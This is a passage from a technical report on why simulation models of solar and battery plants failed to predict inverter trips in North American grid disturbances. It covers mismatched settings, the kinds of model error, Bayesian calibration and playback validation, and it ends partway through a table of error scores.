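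The approximation is crude because the model accepts only one low-voltage threshold, while some inverters stop based on several combinations of voltage and time. The model can delay the return of active current but not of reactive current. The engineer also has to turn off a setting in the converter block that would otherwise override the tables. According to Guttromson and Behnke, planning models of the western grid showed that the Blue Cut and Canyon 2 faults should not have reduced the output of large solar plants at all.

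In several plants, the plant controller applied its normal ramp limit to the recovery from momentary cessation, so an inverter that could have returned to full output within half a second might take up to two minutes. NERC and WECC suggest that the plant controller wait about half a second before it resumes sending commands. They found a second cause of slow recovery in one manufacturer's inverters, which restore part of the current quickly and the rest through the slow loop that searches for the panels' best operating voltage. If that loop resets during the fault, it may restart far from that voltage.

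The five-second limit the task force set after Blue Cut soon looked too long. Early studies after Canyon 2 found possible wide-area stability problems when the delay exceeded half a second.

At Odessa in 2021, the same interaction between momentary cessation and the ramp limit reduced one plant's output by 153 megawatts. NERC and Texas RE wrote that the dynamic models submitted before connection should have shown this interaction, and that planners could easily have identified it by simulating normal faults. The limits of positive-sequence simulation do not explain why the interaction was missing from the models.

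At one plant in the 2022 event, the inverters had no backup power supply for their electronics and relied on momentary cessation to avoid tripping at low voltage. NERC called this a hardware limitation but did not accept it as a legitimate reason for the plant's poor performance.

### Feeder relays

Even if every inverter rides through a disturbance, a relay on the feeder can disconnect them all. At one plant in the 2021 Odessa event, all the feeder relays tripped on overvoltage, and the plant lost 147 megawatts. The relays were set to trip instantaneously at 1.2 pu, exactly on the PRC-024 curve, and the owner could not say what equipment they were protecting.

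A recording from one feeder shows how a plant can cause such a trip itself. The inverters stopped injecting current during the fault and waited 100 milliseconds after the voltage recovered. They then followed the plant controller's last set point, which was to inject reactive power. The voltage was already high, so the inverters should have been absorbing reactive power to lower it. Instead, they injected roughly equal amounts of active and reactive current, the voltage rose further, and every feeder tripped.

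Feeder relays also tripped on underfrequency. NERC and Texas RE concluded that one relay in 2021 had measured frequency correctly over its three-cycle window, but the owner had set the delay to zero, while the manufacturer recommends at least five cycles. In 2022, feeder relays again tripped with no delay, this time at 57.5 hertz. A relay with a three-cycle window would read 57.5 hertz on a grid running at exactly 60 hertz if the phase stepped back by 45 degrees. Grid recorders registered brief local frequencies as low as 58.83 hertz during the event, although system frequency never fell below 59.7 hertz.

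### What each simulation method can represent

In their report on the 2021 event, NERC and Texas RE classified the causes of solar trips by whether each method could model them accurately. Their table covers only trips, so it leaves out momentary cessation.

| Cause of tripping | Positive-sequence simulation | EMT simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequency calculation | No | Yes |
| Ac overvoltage shorter than a cycle | No | Yes |
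| PLL loss of synchronism | No | Yes |
| Phase jump | Yes | Yes |
| Dc reverse current | No | Yes |
| Low dc voltage | No | Yes |
| Ac overcurrent | No | Yes |
| Ac overvoltage shorter than a cycle, feeder relay | No | Yes |
| Underfrequency, feeder relay | No | No |

The last row contradicts a statement elsewhere in the same report that EMT simulations can model every form of tripping. NERC and Texas RE attribute the exception to the very limited relay models available in EMT software. The EMT method itself can represent a frequency relay, because the relay calculates frequency from the voltage waveform, which an EMT simulation already computes.

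The table's title included both "capabilities and practices", but its two columns covered only capabilities. NERC corrected this after the 2022 event by splitting the comparison in two. The webinar slides cover whether the models can recreate each cause of reduction and, separately, whether they do so in practice. The slides also explicitly distinguish loss of synchronism from phase-jump tripping. The 2021 report had listed them separately in the table but had described loss of synchronism as a trip on a 10-degree shift, which made the two easy to confuse.

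Inverter manufacturers similarly told NERC that positive-sequence simulations cannot capture instantaneous quantities and do not represent complicated PLL logic or the dc bus. Those limits explain most of the first column, but not why the models lacked phase-jump trips or slow recovery through the plant controller, which positive-sequence simulation could have shown.

### What the supplied models left out

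ERCOT reviewed 18 of the solar plants affected in 2021 and found EMT models for 15. But owners had submitted most of these before ERCOT introduced more detailed requirements, and the models still needed a quality review. For positive-sequence studies, 16 of the 18 plants used standard library models and two had user-defined ones.

For the 2022 event, ESIG reports that none of the positive-sequence or EMT models could recreate the ride-through performance of their plants. According to the 2021 table, EMT simulation could represent nearly all the causes. The EMT models therefore failed mainly because of missing functions or wrong settings, but this result alone doesn't show which.

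NERC found that modelers commonly omitted many protections, including ac overcurrent protection, dc bus protection and the protection of equipment outside the inverters. Some plant models had no feeder protection, partly because relay models verified by the manufacturer were not always available.

Models commonly replace the panels and the dc bus with an ideal source, which holds the dc voltage constant regardless of what happens on the ac side. This may be harmless in a study of ac voltage control, but the model cannot reproduce the ripple that tripped inverters at three plants in 2022. Adding the trip function to such a model would not help, because the voltage it measures would never change.

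NERC considered it technically feasible to model the dc protections, but no rule explicitly required it. Manufacturers likewise said that nobody had specified what a model had to include. They asked for stronger requirements for both positive-sequence and EMT models, to make expectations consistent and give them a justification for improving their models. NERC wanted the models to represent every form of protection and control that can trip the plant, and wanted those functions tested. ESIG's *EMT Training Combined Presentation Files* (2025) still teaches engineers much the same principle.

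The manufacturers' explanation is plausible for the dc side, where a full model takes extra work that no customer had requested. It is less convincing for a function such as phase-jump protection, which the manufacturer had left enabled at most of its plants. The manufacturer knew this function could shut down the inverter, but a planner who received a model without it could not easily tell that it was missing.

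## How far do installed settings and firmware differ from the submitted models?

A model can include every protection in a plant and still fail to predict a trip, because its settings may differ from those in the equipment. NERC (2025) compared model and field settings using data on 150 inverter-based resources (IBRs). The voltage at which the inverters enter ride-through mode was the same in the field settings and the owner's model file in only 38 percent of cases.

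### How a plant and its model drift apart

The first model of a plant is often made before the design is finished. In Ontario, early models are often hypothetical or use typical parameters, according to ESIG's *IBR Plant Commissioning Best Practices II*. The province's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), therefore treats its early conclusions as tentative and gives final approval only after commissioning. In its 2024 alert, NERC nevertheless asked owners to choose control modes and parameters as close as possible to the intended design.

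Once the owner has selected the equipment, engineers tune the settings until the simulated plant meets the grid operator's requirements. Someone then has to transfer these settings to the real equipment, but NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Webinar Series* warns that the people commissioning the plant may never receive them.

A plant and its model may behave differently even when their settings look identical. Engineers from the power company Engie told ESIG that a model may hold the reactive power limit as a fixed number at the inverters, before losses. The real plant controller may apply its limit at the point of interconnection, after losses, and vary it with active power. A number copied directly from one to the other therefore sets a different limit.

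Inverters also arrive with factory default settings. Most manufacturers include some form of anti-islanding protection, which transmission companies' connection requirements usually do not mention. NERC and WECC found that commissioning crews therefore apply the default settings, which suit distribution networks, without checking them.

ESIG's *Change of Management during IBR Plant Interconnection Process and Commissioning* (2025) describes further changes during commissioning, when construction contractors often work with the controller's manufacturer to retune a plant that responds too slowly. One reason for the retuning is that many models leave out communication delays. The Engie engineers said that where the grid operator does not require a report comparing the settings, the model is usually not updated to include these changes. The owner often resubmits the old model as the "as-built"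 one, and the recipient's checks fail to catch it.

A plant keeps changing after it enters service. Manufacturers update the firmware (the software inside the inverters and plant controller), and owners adjust settings after the plant responds badly to a fault. Even a change that improves the plant makes its model less accurate unless someone updates the model too.

### NERC's comparison of 150 plants

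NERC's 2024 alert required owners to fill in a worksheet for each plant. For seven parameters, NERC then compared up to four values:

- **Field:** the as-left setting that the owner reported for the equipment.
- **Typed:** the value that the owner typed into the worksheet's model section.
- **File:** the value in the model file that the owner submitted.
- **Case:** the value in the interconnection-wide case, the shared model of an entire grid that planners use.

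Five of the parameters control primary frequency response, in which a plant adjusts its active power when the grid frequency moves away from 60 hertz. A flag turns the response on or off. The deadband is the range around 60 hertz in which the plant does nothing, and the droop determines how strongly it responds outside that range. In a common scheme, the change in output, as a fraction of the plant's rating, is

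ΔP = (Δf − deadband) / (60 × droop)

where Δf is the size of the frequency deviation in hertz. Suppose that the droop is 5 percent, the deadband is 0.036 hertz and the frequency falls to 59.7 hertz. A plant with power to spare would raise its output by 0.264 / 3, or 8.8 percent of its rating. If the flag is off, it would do nothing.

The other two parameters are the voltages below and above which the inverter's electrical controls enter ride-through mode. They strongly affect the current the inverter injects during a fault. The table gives the percentage of matching values for each pair of sources.

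| Parameter | Field and typed | Field and file | Field and case | Typed and file | Typed and case | File and case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 90 | 87 | 87 | 96 | 81 | 84 |
| Droop gain, high frequency | 44 | 40 | 30 | 69 | 31 | 45 |
| Droop gain, low frequency | 42 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 50 | 70 |
| Deadband, low frequency | 43 | 42 | 35 | 54 | 45 | 68 |
| Deadband, high frequency | 42 | 40 | 33 | 51 | 44 | 70 |
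| Voltage for entering low-voltage ride-through | 35 | 38 | 27 | 93 | 67 | 69 |
| Voltage for entering high-voltage ride-through | 44 | 52 | 37 | 95 | 61 | 66 |

The on/off flag for frequency response matched most often, but it has only two possible values, so even careless answers would often agree. The owner's field answer and model file still disagreed in 13 percent of cases.

Even if every owner submitted a perfect model, the interconnection-wide case would often differ from it, as the last column shows. For the low-voltage threshold, the case differed from the owner's file 31 percent of the time. This helps explain why the case matched the field setting only 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the file.

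#### How much could be data-entry error?

The typed value and the file describe the same model, so they should agree. If they do not, the owner may have made a typing or unit error, or attached a different version of the file.

Unit errors are easy to make because the same setting can be written in several ways. An owner could write the same low-frequency deadband as 0.036 hertz, 0.0006 pu or 59.964 hertz, and a droop of 5 percent corresponds to a gain of 20 in the standard library model. IESO told ESIG that mixing quantities with different per-unit bases is common and easily leads to errors. NERC does not explain how close two values had to be to count as a match, or whether it converted units first.

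For the deadbands, the typed value differed from the file in 46 and 49 percent of cases, and the field setting differed from the file in 58 and 60 percent. Entry errors could therefore account for much of the apparent drift. This is less clear for the droop gains, where the typed value differed from the file in 31 percent of cases and the field setting differed from it in about 60 percent.

Entry errors on the model side explain little of the mismatch in ride-through voltages. For the low-voltage threshold, the typed model value differed from the model file in only 7 percent of cases, while the field setting differed from the file in 62 percent. For the high-voltage threshold, the figures were 5 and 48 percent. This test does not catch errors in the field values, however. An owner who entered 90 percent instead of 0.9 pu, or reported a trip threshold by mistake, would create a mismatch even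 if the model were correct.

#### What the comparison cannot show

NERC relied on what owners reported and did not read the settings from the inverters. The percentages also do not measure how large the differences are. If the field setting is 0.90 pu, model thresholds of 0.88 pu and 0.50 pu both count as mismatches, though the second would usually matter far more.

A mismatch may be deliberate. A standard library model accepts only one low-voltage threshold, so an engineer might choose a number that differs from the real settings to make the model behave more like the plant. NERC acknowledges that matching library parameters to installed products can be very difficult. Conversely, a plant could match on all seven parameters and still have a badly wrong model, because an inverter has thousands of parameters and the comparison included no trip settings.

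NERC concluded that the mismatches show a "significant breakdown" in how well models represent installed settings. The ride-through voltages support this conclusion better than the deadbands do, but none of the figures measures how often a model would predict the wrong response to a fault.

### What owners know about their own plants

In the same worksheets, 66 percent of protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. This is a separate problem from model error, since a model can accurately reproduce an unnecessarily tight setting, but it means that many plants may trip before their hardware requires it. NERC accepts that some margin may be necessary to protect equipment and staff.

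An earlier survey, of solar plants only, had a similar result. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report* (2023) found that owners had based only 32 percent of 6,751 voltage and frequency protection settings on the equipment's maximum capability. The share ranged from 29 percent for high-frequency protection to 37 percent for low-voltage protection. Many voltage settings were exactly on the PRC-024 curve, which suggests that they were chosen to comply with the standard rather than to allow the widest safe range.

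In both surveys, many owners could not readily provide basic information about their plants. Several major owners had trouble obtaining even the plant controller's settings for the 2024 worksheet, and NERC extended the deadline by two months because so few had responded. Some owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheet.

Manufacturers told NERC in 2023 that they often lose track of a plant after commissioning, and that their continued support depends on the service contract. Owners can also change some settings themselves, so the manufacturer's records may be out of date. Consultants struggled to get information from both owners and manufacturers. Some plants may therefore have no complete and current record to compare with the model.

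Manufacturer-specific models would make it easier to compare submitted models with installed settings, because they usually match those settings more closely than library models do. NERC wants planners to receive both types, but only 7 percent of owners submitted both, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*.

### What investigators found in the field

#### The California battery plants

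The four battery plants in the 2022 California events had entered service in the spring of 2021. NERC and WECC concluded that poor commissioning had contributed significantly to their performance. None had the inverters' fast logging turned on, and none met CAISO's requirement to record data every 10 milliseconds. Several plants' meters froze on the last value when the fault began.

The remaining records were hard to interpret. One owner reported that five of a plant's 45 inverters had tripped, but five inverters at rated power could account for only about 13 of the 26 megawatts the plant had lost. Other owners had recorded trips lasting tens of seconds as momentary cessation. An engineer correcting a model from these records could easily have introduced new errors.

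CAISO notified the owners that they had breached their interconnection agreements. All but one of the plants then received new inverter software, which raised the trip threshold for unbalanced dc voltage and activated low-voltage ride-through sooner. The manufacturer's laboratory tests showed the effect of the changes, and the upgraded plants performed better during a fault in February 2023. But the corrective actions that NERC and WECC list do not include new models. A model that matched the old software would now trip at the wrong threshold.

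Changing the settings does not always solve the problem. The owner of one solar plant had revised its inverters' trip settings a few months before the April event because the old settings sat directly on the PRC-024 curve. The fault still tripped 192 inverters on low voltage.

#### Southwest Utah

After the 2023 disturbance in Utah, plant owners discovered settings they had not expected. One 180-megawatt plant lost 174 megawatts, and its owner found that the switches for low- and high-voltage ride-through were off in all but two inverters. Those two stayed connected but went into momentary cessation, which the owner had not expected either. NERC and WECC could not establish how much current the other inverters had injected during the fault before they tripped.

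At another plant, the protection settings that the owner reported differed from the manufacturer's as-left record. The owner could not change these settings, and neither party knew which version was correct. This seriously complicates any comparison like NERC's, because the model might match only one of the two records.

NERC and WECC did not review the plants' models in depth, and PacifiCorp had no EMT models of them. The Utah findings therefore show that settings differed from the owners' expectations and records, but not how far they differed from the submitted models.

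#### The western events of 2024

In one of the four western events of 2024, owners had already changed their plants' settings to improve the response to faults. A firmware update then restored the old settings, and the plants tripped. CAISO, NERC, and WECC do not say which event this was or how many plants were involved. If the owners had submitted new models after changing the settings, the update would have made those models wrong.

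According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), WECC staff later presented the events to a working group in Texas and attributed them to settings, including firmware resets, not to fundamental equipment limits. This suggests that many of the plants could have performed better without new hardware, but readers cannot check this without a breakdown of the events by cause.

### How to control and audit the settings

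The power company AES presented a procedure to ESIG in 2025 for checking that installed settings match the approved model. After the grid operator has approved the model, the inverter manufacturer converts the model's settings into a list for the commissioning crew. The crew uploads the list to the equipment and immediately downloads the settings to verify them. It repeats this check when the inverters first run while energized, and again when the whole plant is tested. At one plant, these checks showed that one set of inverters had different settings from the rest, and the crew corrected them on site.

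IESO also wants evidence from the equipment that the model contains the as-left settings, and accepts configuration files, screenshots and photographs. It does not consider commissioning complete until the model has been verified and compared with test measurements. Last-minute studies with updated settings are common, and the plant cannot enter commercial operation without them. IESO does let owners finish some paperwork afterward.

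After commissioning, the owner needs a way to notice changes. AES asks manufacturers to make some settings visible to the plant's monitoring system, so that an alarm can flag a change even if the manufacturer has not announced it. When an update requires new settings, the owner should confirm that they meet the requirements, update the model, repeat the tests and inform the utility.

The firmware version matters too, because an update can change how a function works without changing its parameters, and a settings download alone could miss that. In *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), the alert that followed the worksheet analysis, NERC asks owners to record the firmware versions, protection settings, and control modes of their inverters and plant controllers. It also asks them to track firmware changes, make sure that updates do not reset parameters to factory defaults,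 and check that the model and equipment still agree before they install a change. These actions are voluntary. CAISO, NERC, and WECC similarly recommend that the owner understand and approve every change to firmware or software.

Owners cannot audit many inverter parameters because manufacturers hide them to protect their intellectual property. Manufacturers also often have more detailed remote access to a plant than its owner does. Participants in the ESIG forum proposed a standard set of visible parameters, similar to the standard numbers that identify functions in protective relays. The wind turbine manufacturer Vestas has developed tools that can produce a model with a site's as-left settings within hours, but they may not work for older turbines.

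Grid operators can also check periodically. ERCOT requires owners to submit ride-through data when they apply, when they register and at two later milestones before full operation. Owners must update the data after any change to settings or equipment that affects the plant's response at its connection, and ERCOT contacts them every year to confirm that the data is still accurate. But in March 2026, ERCOT staff reported that many submissions were incomplete or lacked the settings and documents needed to review them.

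## What kinds of error separate a simulation from the plant?

The mismatched settings that NERC found are only one way a model can be wrong. In its May 2025 alert, NERC wrote that its own studies could not replicate how the plants and the grid behaved in the major disturbances. A failed replication shows that a model is wrong but not which part to fix. The errors fall into three kinds, each with its own test.

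A *wrong parameter* is a wrong number in the right equation. For example, the model may have a droop of 5 percent while the plant controller is set to 4 percent. To test for this, an engineer enters the as-left setting in the model and reruns the simulation. If that number was the only error, the model will now match every recorded event, including those nobody used to choose the number.

A *structural simplification* is an equation that cannot produce the plant's behavior at any parameter value. The test is to tune the parameters to fit as well as possible and see whether a large error remains. *A Proportional-Integral Model for Fractional Voltage Tripping of Distributed Energy Resources* (2024) applies this test to models that predict how many small inverters trip at abnormal voltage. After tuning, one existing model still differed significantly from a detailed simulation, which the paper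 attributes to the model's structure. A new model with different equations had an average error of about 1 percent.

*Unmodeled logic* is a protection or control function that is in the plant but not in the model. It is technically also a structural error, but the function does nothing until a measurement crosses a threshold, so the model may match the plant perfectly until then. To find unmodeled logic, an engineer has to list the functions enabled in the equipment, look for each one in the model, and simulate disturbances that cross the thresholds.

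The cause of an error is separate from its kind. An outdated model file can contain any of the three kinds. It has a wrong parameter if the owner has since changed the droop, missing logic if a firmware update has added a trip function, and wrong equations if the update replaced the PLL's algorithm. A wrong droop could also come from a typing error or a factory reset. An owner who knows the cause can prevent the next error, but how to repair the current model depends on the kind.

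### The discrepancy formula

Statisticians write the difference between a simulation and reality as an extra term. The usual starting point is Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who illustrated their method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk. Without measurement noise and a scaling factor, their formula is

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x)

For a power plant, x describes the disturbance, for example by the depth of the voltage dip and the size of the phase jump. The plant's response is y, the simulation is f, and its parameters are θ. The last term, δ, is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even when every parameter has its true value.

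Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, call this remainder the intrinsic discrepancy, as distinct from parametric discrepancy, which disappears once θ is correct. Structural simplifications and unmodeled logic both contribute to δ, but usually in different ways. A simplification tends to cause some error in many disturbances, so ordinary records contain traces of it. With unmodeled logic, δ is zero on one side of a threshold and may equal the plant's entire output on the other.

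Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates θ and δ together from measurements. It models δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that usually favors smooth ones. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers still widely consider the method a gold standard for predictions within the range of the data.

A discrepancy term offers little protection beyond the range of the data used to fit it. O'Hagan (2015) explains in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that data from one range contain no information about the discrepancy far outside it, so predictions there revert to those of the calibrated simulator. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) adds that engineers can neither fit nor test a discrepancy term for a quantity of interest that nobody has measured.

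Li and Xiong are more optimistic about extrapolation. Their method accurately predicted how mirrors for chip manufacturing respond to temperatures far above those in the data. However, it assumes that the discrepancy varies smoothly enough for its behavior in one range to help predict its behavior in the next, which is not the case when an inverter trips.

### A plant that trips at 15 degrees

Suppose a plant producing 100 megawatts has phase-jump protection, which disconnects the inverters when the voltage angle suddenly shifts by more than 15 degrees. The plant returns to 100 megawatts within a second after a smaller shift, but produces nothing after a larger one.

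The model lacks this trip. Its only parameter, θ, is the number of megawatts lost per degree of phase jump:

f(x, θ) = 100 − θx

The plant's recorder has captured three faults, with jumps of 4, 8 and 12 degrees. Output returned to 100 megawatts each time, so the best fit is θ = 0, which is also the true value. The model matches all three records exactly. The next fault causes a jump of 20 degrees. The model predicts 100 megawatts and the plant produces none, so δ(20) = −100.

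More records of small faults would not have prevented this. A thousand recorded jumps of up to 12 degrees would confirm that θ is zero, but they would be equally consistent with a trip at 15 degrees, a trip at 40 degrees or no trip at all.

An engineer might try to absorb the new event by tuning θ. Least squares, the usual method, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Only the last event has a loss, so the result is

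θ = (20 × 100) / (4² + 8² + 12² + 20²) ≈ 3.2

| Phase jump (degrees) | Plant output (MW) | Model before tuning (MW) | Model after tuning (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

Tuning reduces the sum of squared errors from 10,000 to about 3,600, but it leaves the model wrong in all four events, including the three it previously got exactly right. In a study of ordinary faults, the tuned model would show losses that never happen, and at 16 degrees it would predict 49 megawatts from a plant that has tripped.

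If the engineer leaves θ at zero and adds the missing trip, the model matches all four events with any threshold between 12 and 20 degrees, and the records cannot narrow that range. Most real protections are harder to determine because they combine a threshold with a delay. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of models for large computing sites, points out that a single voltage dip bounds such a pair from only one side.

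Suppose a plant rides through a 50-millisecond dip to 0.7 pu. Either its trip threshold is below 0.7 pu or its delay is longer than 50 milliseconds, and the record does not show which. If it then trips during a 100-millisecond dip to 0.5 pu, the threshold must be above 0.5 pu and the delay shorter than 100 milliseconds. Many combinations of threshold and delay still fit both events, but a correct settings file contains the actual values. *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) takes protection parameters from the site's settings and fits only the other parameters to data, because routine records often contain no trips.

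In the 2021 Odessa investigation, ordinary records did not help explain why one plant's reactive power rose from about 9 to 16 megavars when all its inverters tripped. ERCOT checked the plant's reactive power at night and found only a small injection, and NERC and Texas RE describe a simulation with all inverters off that gave the same result. The extra reactive power came from the output capacitors, which stay connected when these inverters stop switching. Apparently neither the night records nor the simulation represented an inverter that had stopped switching with its capacitors still connected.

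### How calibration confuses the kinds

In the 15-degree example, the tuned model fits visibly badly. With a milder structural error, tuning can shift a parameter to compensate, and the fit then looks good. O'Hagan demonstrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator calculates the work as y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. But the machine's losses from friction and other causes grow with effort, so the work it actually does is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

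O'Hagan fitted the simulator to simulated measurements, ignoring the discrepancy. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value was three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so the additional data had mainly increased confidence in a wrong answer.

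A best-fit value that changes with the range of the data is a warning sign, because a true physical constant would not. Even with unlimited measurements, O'Hagan's estimate is 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) therefore recommends calibrating against several operating conditions to separate the effects of parameters from those of discrepancy.

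Adding δ to the fit makes the estimate of β less overconfident, but does not by itself recover the true value. For any value of θ, some δ makes the formula match reality exactly, because δ can be whatever is left over. Measurements of y alone therefore cannot determine how much of the error comes from θ and how much from δ. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered the true efficiency only after they included realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's slides, this knowledge is that the losses start at zero and grow with effort.

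Unlike climate scientists, for example, engineers have the advantage that many of a plant's parameters are settings someone entered into the equipment. If they can read θ from the equipment and hold it fixed, any remaining error other than measurement error must belong to δ. They cannot separate parameter error from δ this way when they cannot read the settings, or when a parameter in a generic model has no counterpart in the equipment.

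It also fails if a modeler deliberately used a value different from the installed setting to compensate for a structural error. Correcting that value may then make the model's predictions worse.

An implausible fitted value can also reveal a structural error. About six minutes after the Odessa fault, the grid frequency briefly reached 60.028 hertz, 0.011 hertz above the deadband. With a droop of 5 percent, a plant should have reduced its output by 0.37 percent of its rating. NERC and Texas RE found that several plants reduced it far more, in one case because the frequency response interacted with the ramp controls. Suppose one of these plants had reduced its output by 10 percent of its rating. A model could match this with a droop of about 0.18 percent, but it would then predict that the plant's output would change by its full rating if the frequency moved only 0.11 hertz beyond the deadband.

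### Hard cases

How an error is classified depends on the model as well as the plant. In the 15-degree example, the model lacks the trip function, so the error is unmodeled logic. If an engineer added the function but entered a threshold of 25 degrees instead of 15, the error would be a parameter error. Both models would wrongly predict that the plant stays connected after a 20-degree jump.

If a plant's ride-through mode is disabled, as it was at the 180-megawatt plant in Utah, but the model has the same switch turned on, the model has a parameter error. The engineer can turn the switch off and see whether the simulated plant trips. But some models may lack the switch, or the equations for what the inverter does with the mode disabled, and changing a parameter cannot fix those models. A parameter error can stay hidden just as well as unmodeled logic, because mild disturbances will not reveal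 that the switch is set wrong.

An ideal dc source is a structural simplification, but the model may also lack the dc trip function, and it needs both repairs. Adding only the trip function changes nothing, because the simulated dc voltage stays constant. A realistic dc side would produce the ripple, but without the trip function the simulated plant would stay connected. An engineer who tests one repair at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters.

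A model can misrepresent a relay with zero delay through any of the three kinds of error. At Odessa, one such relay disconnected 21 megawatts of inverters on a brief underfrequency reading. A model that gives the relay the recommended five-cycle delay has a wrong parameter, and one that omits the relay has unmodeled logic. A positive-sequence model may include the relay with its actual zero delay but fail to compute the distorted waveform that triggered it, which is a structural simplification. The plant's zero-delay setting is itself a mistake, but an accurate model should reproduce it until the owner corrects it.

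A sudden error can also be hard to tell from a gradual one. Inverters in the same plant may experience slightly different phase jumps, so the plant's total loss can rise in steps over several degrees. In coarse data, these steps could look like a smooth structural error.

### Matching the repair to the error

The best way to correct a wrong parameter is to read the setting from the equipment and enter it in the model. Fitting the parameter to measurements is a reasonable second choice for a control that acts continuously, such as droop, if the rest of the model is sound, but a poor one for a trip setting that no recorded event has tested.

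Correcting a structural simplification requires different equations, and sometimes a different simulation method. If these are impractical, engineers can estimate δ from measurements and use the model only within the range those measurements cover. They can also keep using the simple model for questions that the simplification does not affect.

Planners need information from the manufacturer to add missing logic to a model, because they cannot fit a function they do not know exists. Once the function is in the model, someone has to test it on both sides of its threshold. ESIG (2022) states, in answers to webinar questions, that modeling certain protections could help greatly in finding harmful settings early, but that modeling all of them is not practical. Engineers therefore have to choose which functions to model, and those that can disconnect many inverters during an ordinary fault seem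 the obvious place to start.

Sometimes the owner can remove the discrepancy by changing the plant rather than the model. For example, the owner can disable a protection that serves no purpose at a transmission-connected plant. This works unless another unmodeled protection then trips the inverters.

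## How is a plant model checked against a recorded disturbance?

On August 10, 1996, the western North American grid split into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) simulated the event with the standard planning models used by the region's utilities, but the simulated grid stayed stable.

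The real breakup took about six minutes. A 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree and flashed over, which pushed its power onto neighboring lines and lowered the voltage. Five minutes later, thirteen generators at the McNary hydro plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power then began swinging back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the damping of this swing turned negative and reached −7.62 percent, although planners had expected such a swing to die out under these conditions. If that figure is a damping ratio as usually defined, each swing was about 60 percent larger than the one before.

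The standard models also missed the slow decline in voltage, and the simulated frequency dip was only 60 percent as deep as the real one. Kosterev and colleagues traced the errors largely to controls that the models simplified or left out. They built a detailed model of a long direct-current line, whose controls had made the swings worse, and added the signals that told some hydro plants to raise their output. They also added voltage controls at other hydro plants and removed the speed governors of large steam plants, because many of those plants do not respond within the first minutes. The corrected simulation came close to the recordings:

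| Stage | Recorded swing | Swing in the corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After some plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

The agreement is stronger evidence for some of the changes than for others. After the corrections to plants and lines, the simulation still had too much damping, so the engineers changed the model of customer demand to improve the match. They had a good reason, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that Saturday, but they chose the final mix already knowing the recorded response they were trying to match.

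Utilities in the region temporarily used the corrected models to set limits on power transfers while their coordinating council ran a large program to verify the data of individual plants. NERC later cited the 1996 outages and the 2003 blackout in eastern North America in a white paper as examples of why model validation matters.

### Playback, step by step

Engineers can check one plant without simulating the rest of the grid. They record the voltage and frequency where the plant connects, feed the recording into the plant model, and compare the model's output with the plant's. This is called playback, or play-in.

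1. **Get a recording.** It usually comes from a phasor measurement unit (PMU), which reports the size and angle of the voltage and current 30 to 60 times a second, or from a digital fault recorder, which stores the waveform of each phase.
2. **Match the starting point.** The simulated plant must begin with the same voltage, active power and reactive power as the real one, and with the same control modes.
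3. **Replace the grid with a controlled voltage source.** The source reproduces the recorded voltage and frequency at the point of interconnection.
4. **Compare active and reactive power.** The voltage itself is no test, because the simulation forces it to match.
5. **Score the error and look for its cause.** An engineer first compares the model's settings with those in the equipment, then checks for missing functions, and only then considers tuning.

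The type of recording determines which faults the engineer can reproduce. *Model Validation based on Events* (Cheng and Rose, 2025) describes how ERCOT checks models against recorded disturbances with two free tools, DMView for positive-sequence models and PMView for EMT models. PMView plays PMU data back as a balanced three-phase voltage, and fault-recorder data as a separate voltage for each phase. Most grid disturbances are unbalanced, so Cheng and Rose warn that a positive-sequence check may not be enough for an inverter plant, although it may be for a synchronous generator.

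Fault recordings are much shorter than PMU recordings, so PMView can switch from one to the other during the simulation. The user has to align the two recordings by hand. At 60 hertz, a one-millisecond alignment error shifts the phase by 21.6 degrees, which would be enough to trigger the 15-degree phase-jump protection found at Odessa. The model could then trip during a disturbance that the real plant rode through.

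In playback, the simulated plant also cannot affect the grid voltage. If the real inverters pushed the voltage up by injecting reactive power, the recording already contains that rise, and the simulated voltage will rise whether or not the model injects anything. *Post-Commissioning Model Validation of IBR Plants* (Pourbeik, 2025) lists two alternatives. The engineer can put an impedance between the plant and an ideal source, so that the plant's current affects the voltage at the plant, or can model part or all of the surrounding grid, which requires data from the transmission company.

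### Scoring the match

A common score is the normalized root-mean-square error:

NRMSE = √( Σ (Pmeasured − Psimulated)² / N ) / Prated

Here N is the number of measurements and Prated is the plant's rated power. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but the score is still an average over the whole recording.

Suppose a 100-megawatt plant with 100 inverters is running at full output. The recording lasts 20 seconds, with 60 measurements a second, and a fault occurs after two seconds. Consider three different models, each with one error:

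| Error in the model | Size and duration | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Output is too high from the start | 10 MW for 20 seconds | 10% |
| Misses a trip of ten inverters | 10 MW for 18 seconds | 9.5% |
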